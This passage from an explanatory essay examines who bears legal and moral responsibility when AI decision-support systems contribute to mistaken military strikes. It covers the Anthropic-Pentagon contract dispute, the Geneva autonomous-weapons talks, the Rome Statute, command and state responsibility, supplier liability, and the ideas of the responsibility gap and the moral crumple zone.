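President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, which it must then review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and on 16 September Oliverio still cited the 2023 text as the department's requirement.

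The memorandum also rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the new one places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The passage stating that commanders "remain responsible and accountable" lists obligations concerning free speech, surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't address who answers to a family in another country after a wrongful strike, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue.

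### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The January strategy led to a dispute over whether a company can restrict how the military uses its AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

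Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as described in a court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

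The Pentagon wanted Claude available for every lawful purpose, and feared that a supplier could interfere with a system that troops depended on. The June memorandum turned that concern into policy by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable such a system or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government has a reasonable case, since voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and a commander can't renegotiate a contract during a battle.

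Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It argued in court that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The company's terms mattered because "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law and the department's own policy. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after a review, whereas changing a contract would have required both sides to agree.

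The courts have split over two legal designations of Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one, under a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised functions. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

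The appeals court decided whether the department had grounds to exclude a supplier and did not rule on whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable. Neither side's position would settle the truck case. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare probably doesn't apply if Claude summarises the evidence and a person approves the strike. Claude was reportedly already part of Maven while that ban was in the company's terms.

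### Geneva, November 2026

International negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also focus on weapons that act without a person. The convention has 128 member states and restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The legal news service Jurist reports that a group of government experts instead has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will then decide whether it should be binding.

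The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

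Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". Drafting a text before settling its legal force lets states work on definitions and limits while they disagree about a treaty. But governments may draft differently if they don't know whether the result will bind them, and any of them can still block consensus in 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. During the conference, it had urged governments not to delay if they wanted people to keep meaningful control over decisions to use force. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. It would allow others only with human supervision and limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate.

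Decision-support systems are largely outside these talks. Jurist cites United Nations guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition, so the experts could in theory choose a wider one. A 2023 American political declaration on military AI covers decision support, but it isn't legally binding. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. As a result, when a strike begins with a system's recommendation, it is mostly the ordinary law of war that governs the strike and determines which people and states can be held responsible.

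### The operator, and why an honest mistake may not be a crime

If the operator believed the software's label and recommended a strike, but the truck was carrying flour, the driver's death may be wrongful without being a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects is a crime only if the accused acted intentionally and, generally, with knowledge of the relevant facts. Lawyers call these requirements the mental element.

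An operator who honestly thought the truck carried rockets did not intend to attack a civilian truck. Article 32 of the statute excuses a mistake of fact if it removes the mental element of the crime, and its text doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. But judges may not believe that a very unreasonable mistake was honest. An operator who had seen the flour sacks, for example, could hardly claim to have believed the label.

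The law is less clear if the operator knew that the flag was only 27% likely to be right and recommended the strike anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes recklessness, though not negligence. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their statute more narrowly, requiring something close to certainty about the consequences. A 73% chance of hitting a harmless truck might meet the tribunal's standard but not the International Criminal Court's.

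Repeated strikes make it harder to claim ignorance. In the earlier example, 187 vehicles passed two checks and 25 of them were harmless. An operator who approves a strike on one such vehicle can reasonably expect it to be a rocket carrier. After 20 strikes, the chance of having hit at least one harmless vehicle is about 94%. A commander who orders strikes on all 187 can expect to hit about 25 harmless ones without knowing which they are. No court has settled whether that amounts to knowingly attacking civilian objects, since the commander would have spared them if they could have been identified. But the calculation gives investigators a reason to examine whoever set the threshold as well as the operator who applied it.

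The International Criminal Court may have no power over the case anyway, because the United States, Israel and Iran are not members. The court can try crimes committed on the territory of a member, such as Afghanistan, but American troops normally answer to American military law. That law includes lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty through neglect, that don't require intent to harm civilians.

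In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. U.S. Central Command announced in 2016 that its investigators had found breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of war. It did not consider the attack a war crime, because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges. A crew misled by targeting software could make the same defence, although software was not to blame in Kunduz.

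### The approval authority and the commander

The approval authority could be guilty of the same crime as the operator, and is also the person most exposed to a charge of launching a disproportionate attack. Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A wrong label can hide that harm from the approval authority, but an accurate collateral damage estimate is written evidence of what that person knew.

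This can make the criminal case weaker for a strike that kills far more people. If the Israeli officers' account is right, commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Whoever approved such a strike could not claim that the deaths were unexpected, and a court would have to decide whether they were clearly excessive. An officer who approved the far deadlier strike on the school in Minab, believing the school was a naval building, might have expected no civilian deaths.

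Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must show that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime
- the commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or have it investigated and punished

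Prosecutors can prove that a commander "should have known" more easily than they can prove actual knowledge. This standard might seem to solve the problem of faulty software, since a commander should know how often the system is wrong.

Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the operator relied honestly on a faulty label, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Software can't replace the operator as the offender, because it has no intent and the law does not treat it as a subordinate. The doctrine applies more easily if reviewers knowingly approved strikes on people they believed to be civilians and the commander ignored reports of it.

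Commanders remain responsible for their own orders. Suppose an exercise with planted alerts shows that reviewers approve 67% of false alerts, and the commander responds by halving the time for each review. The commander is then responsible for making that decision despite evidence of its danger, not for anyone else's guilt. Depending on what the commander expected to happen, the decision could support anything from a reprimand to a criminal charge. Without the exercise, the commander could more easily plead ignorance, which gives a careless headquarters a bad incentive to avoid testing.

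### The state

A state can be responsible for a strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Under rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. Anything soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. A state that commits a wrongful act owes reparation, which can include compensation, even if a private company wrote the software its forces used.

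A mistaken strike is not automatically a breach. Many lawyers would find no breach by the state if staff took every feasible precaution and still had good reason to think the truck carried rockets. If staff skipped a feasible check, as Human Rights Watch argues they did at Minab, the state can be responsible even if everyone involved acted in good faith. State responsibility therefore better suits errors spread across several databases and offices, because nobody has to find one person who knew everything.

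Enforcing it is much harder. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the building. China had the power to press its claim, but most victims' families don't. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied any link and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's decision to attack. Families in Minab would probably meet the same obstacle in an American court.

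### The developer

The developer's engineers knew more than anyone else about how the detector was built, and perhaps about where it fails. If they hid a known defect, they would seem to deserve a large share of the blame. But they would rarely be criminally liable, because aiding a war crime under the Rome Statute generally requires acting for the purpose of facilitating it, and selling a carelessly made product doesn't meet that standard.

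American law also protects military suppliers from many civil claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The case concerned a helicopter door, and these conditions suit such equipment better than software that learns from data and that a company updates every few weeks. A supplier might struggle to show that the government had approved a precise specification for how the software should distinguish a rocket truck from a bakery truck.

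US courts can also dismiss claims because the harm happened in combat. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes, which shot down the plane. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims because the shooting happened during combat. It reasoned that the law doesn't require a military at war, or its suppliers, to take care not to harm the people that force is directed against. Cummings's proposal to end manufacturers' protection would remove this barrier for manufacturers and give them a financial reason to test for rare mistakes before selling a system.

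Contract terms such as "any lawful use" make it clearer that the military is responsible for how it uses the software. If a company cannot stop a particular use, it seems unfair to blame the company for permitting it. Whatever the contract permits, the company would still be responsible for describing the software's error rates honestly. A supplier that advertises 95% accuracy without explaining that most flags could be wrong has contributed to the operator's mistake.

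### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can predict or control well enough to be fairly blamed for it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument has three steps:

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
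2. If a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it is unfair to blame the programmers, who could not foresee its choice, or the commander, who did not control it. Punishing the machine would mean nothing.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but can't be held fully responsible for what they do.

Many military officers would reject the second step, because a commander always answers for what happens under their command. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS likewise placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command". A commander who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will miss and accepts that risk, and someone who deploys an unpredictable weapon can accept responsibility in the same way. Sparrow considers this reply but objects that holding the commander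 responsible becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

The reply is right that a force can always name someone who must explain a strike and accept the consequences, but that person may not deserve blame. A navy may remove a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep, and can defend this as a way to keep captains careful. A criminal court, however, needs to know what the captain did. If a commander always answers for a strike, there is accountability in the first sense, but Sparrow's question about blame remains open.

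The most senior people responsible for a strike may face few consequences. In December 2021, the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike that killed ten civilians. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others.

Decision-support software doesn't fit Sparrow's argument neatly, since a person chooses the strike and can refuse it. Responsibility is still hard to assign because so many people contribute. For the truck, one person might have left an old entry in the database, another lowered the confidence threshold, and a third reported "27%" as "possible". The approving commander then trusted all three. Each could have prevented the driver's death, but each may have made an error too small to be charged for. Philosophers were calling this the problem of many hands long before AI was used in targeting.

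A force can reduce this problem by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. If one named officer must confirm the age of every entry near a target, that officer has clearly failed when nobody does it. Assigning duties won't remove the gap when everyone does their job and the software still makes a mistake no one could have foreseen. In that case it may be more honest to compensate the family and fix the software than to search for someone to punish.

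### The moral crumple zone

Investigators may instead blame the nearest person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over what happened takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

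One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. The operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts put much of the blame for this mistake on them, although the panel had misled them.

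A targeting screen could mislead people in the same way. Suppose the truck's card says "confirmed". The operator thinks a second source has identified rockets, but the software displays the word whenever a colleague opens the card and clicks "accept". After the strike, the log records that the operator approved a confirmed target in 20 seconds. An investigator who reads only the log would probably blame the operator for rushing and miss both the misleading label and the commander's request for 180 decisions an hour.

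Operators can still deserve some blame under Elish's idea. The Predator crew in Uruzgan had hours to watch and chose what to pass on, so blaming them was partly fair. But if they had taken all the blame, they would have been a crumple zone for the ground controller, whose role McHale's report barely examined.

An investigator can separate the two kinds of case by reconstructing what the operator could have done. The investigator needs to find out what the screen showed at the time, whether the operator could open the underlying evidence, how many other cases were waiting, and what had happened to colleagues who refused a strike. An operator who ignored a clear warning despite having ten minutes to spare deserves much of the blame. If the operator had no permission to open the program containing the warning, the blame belongs mostly to the people who set the permissions.
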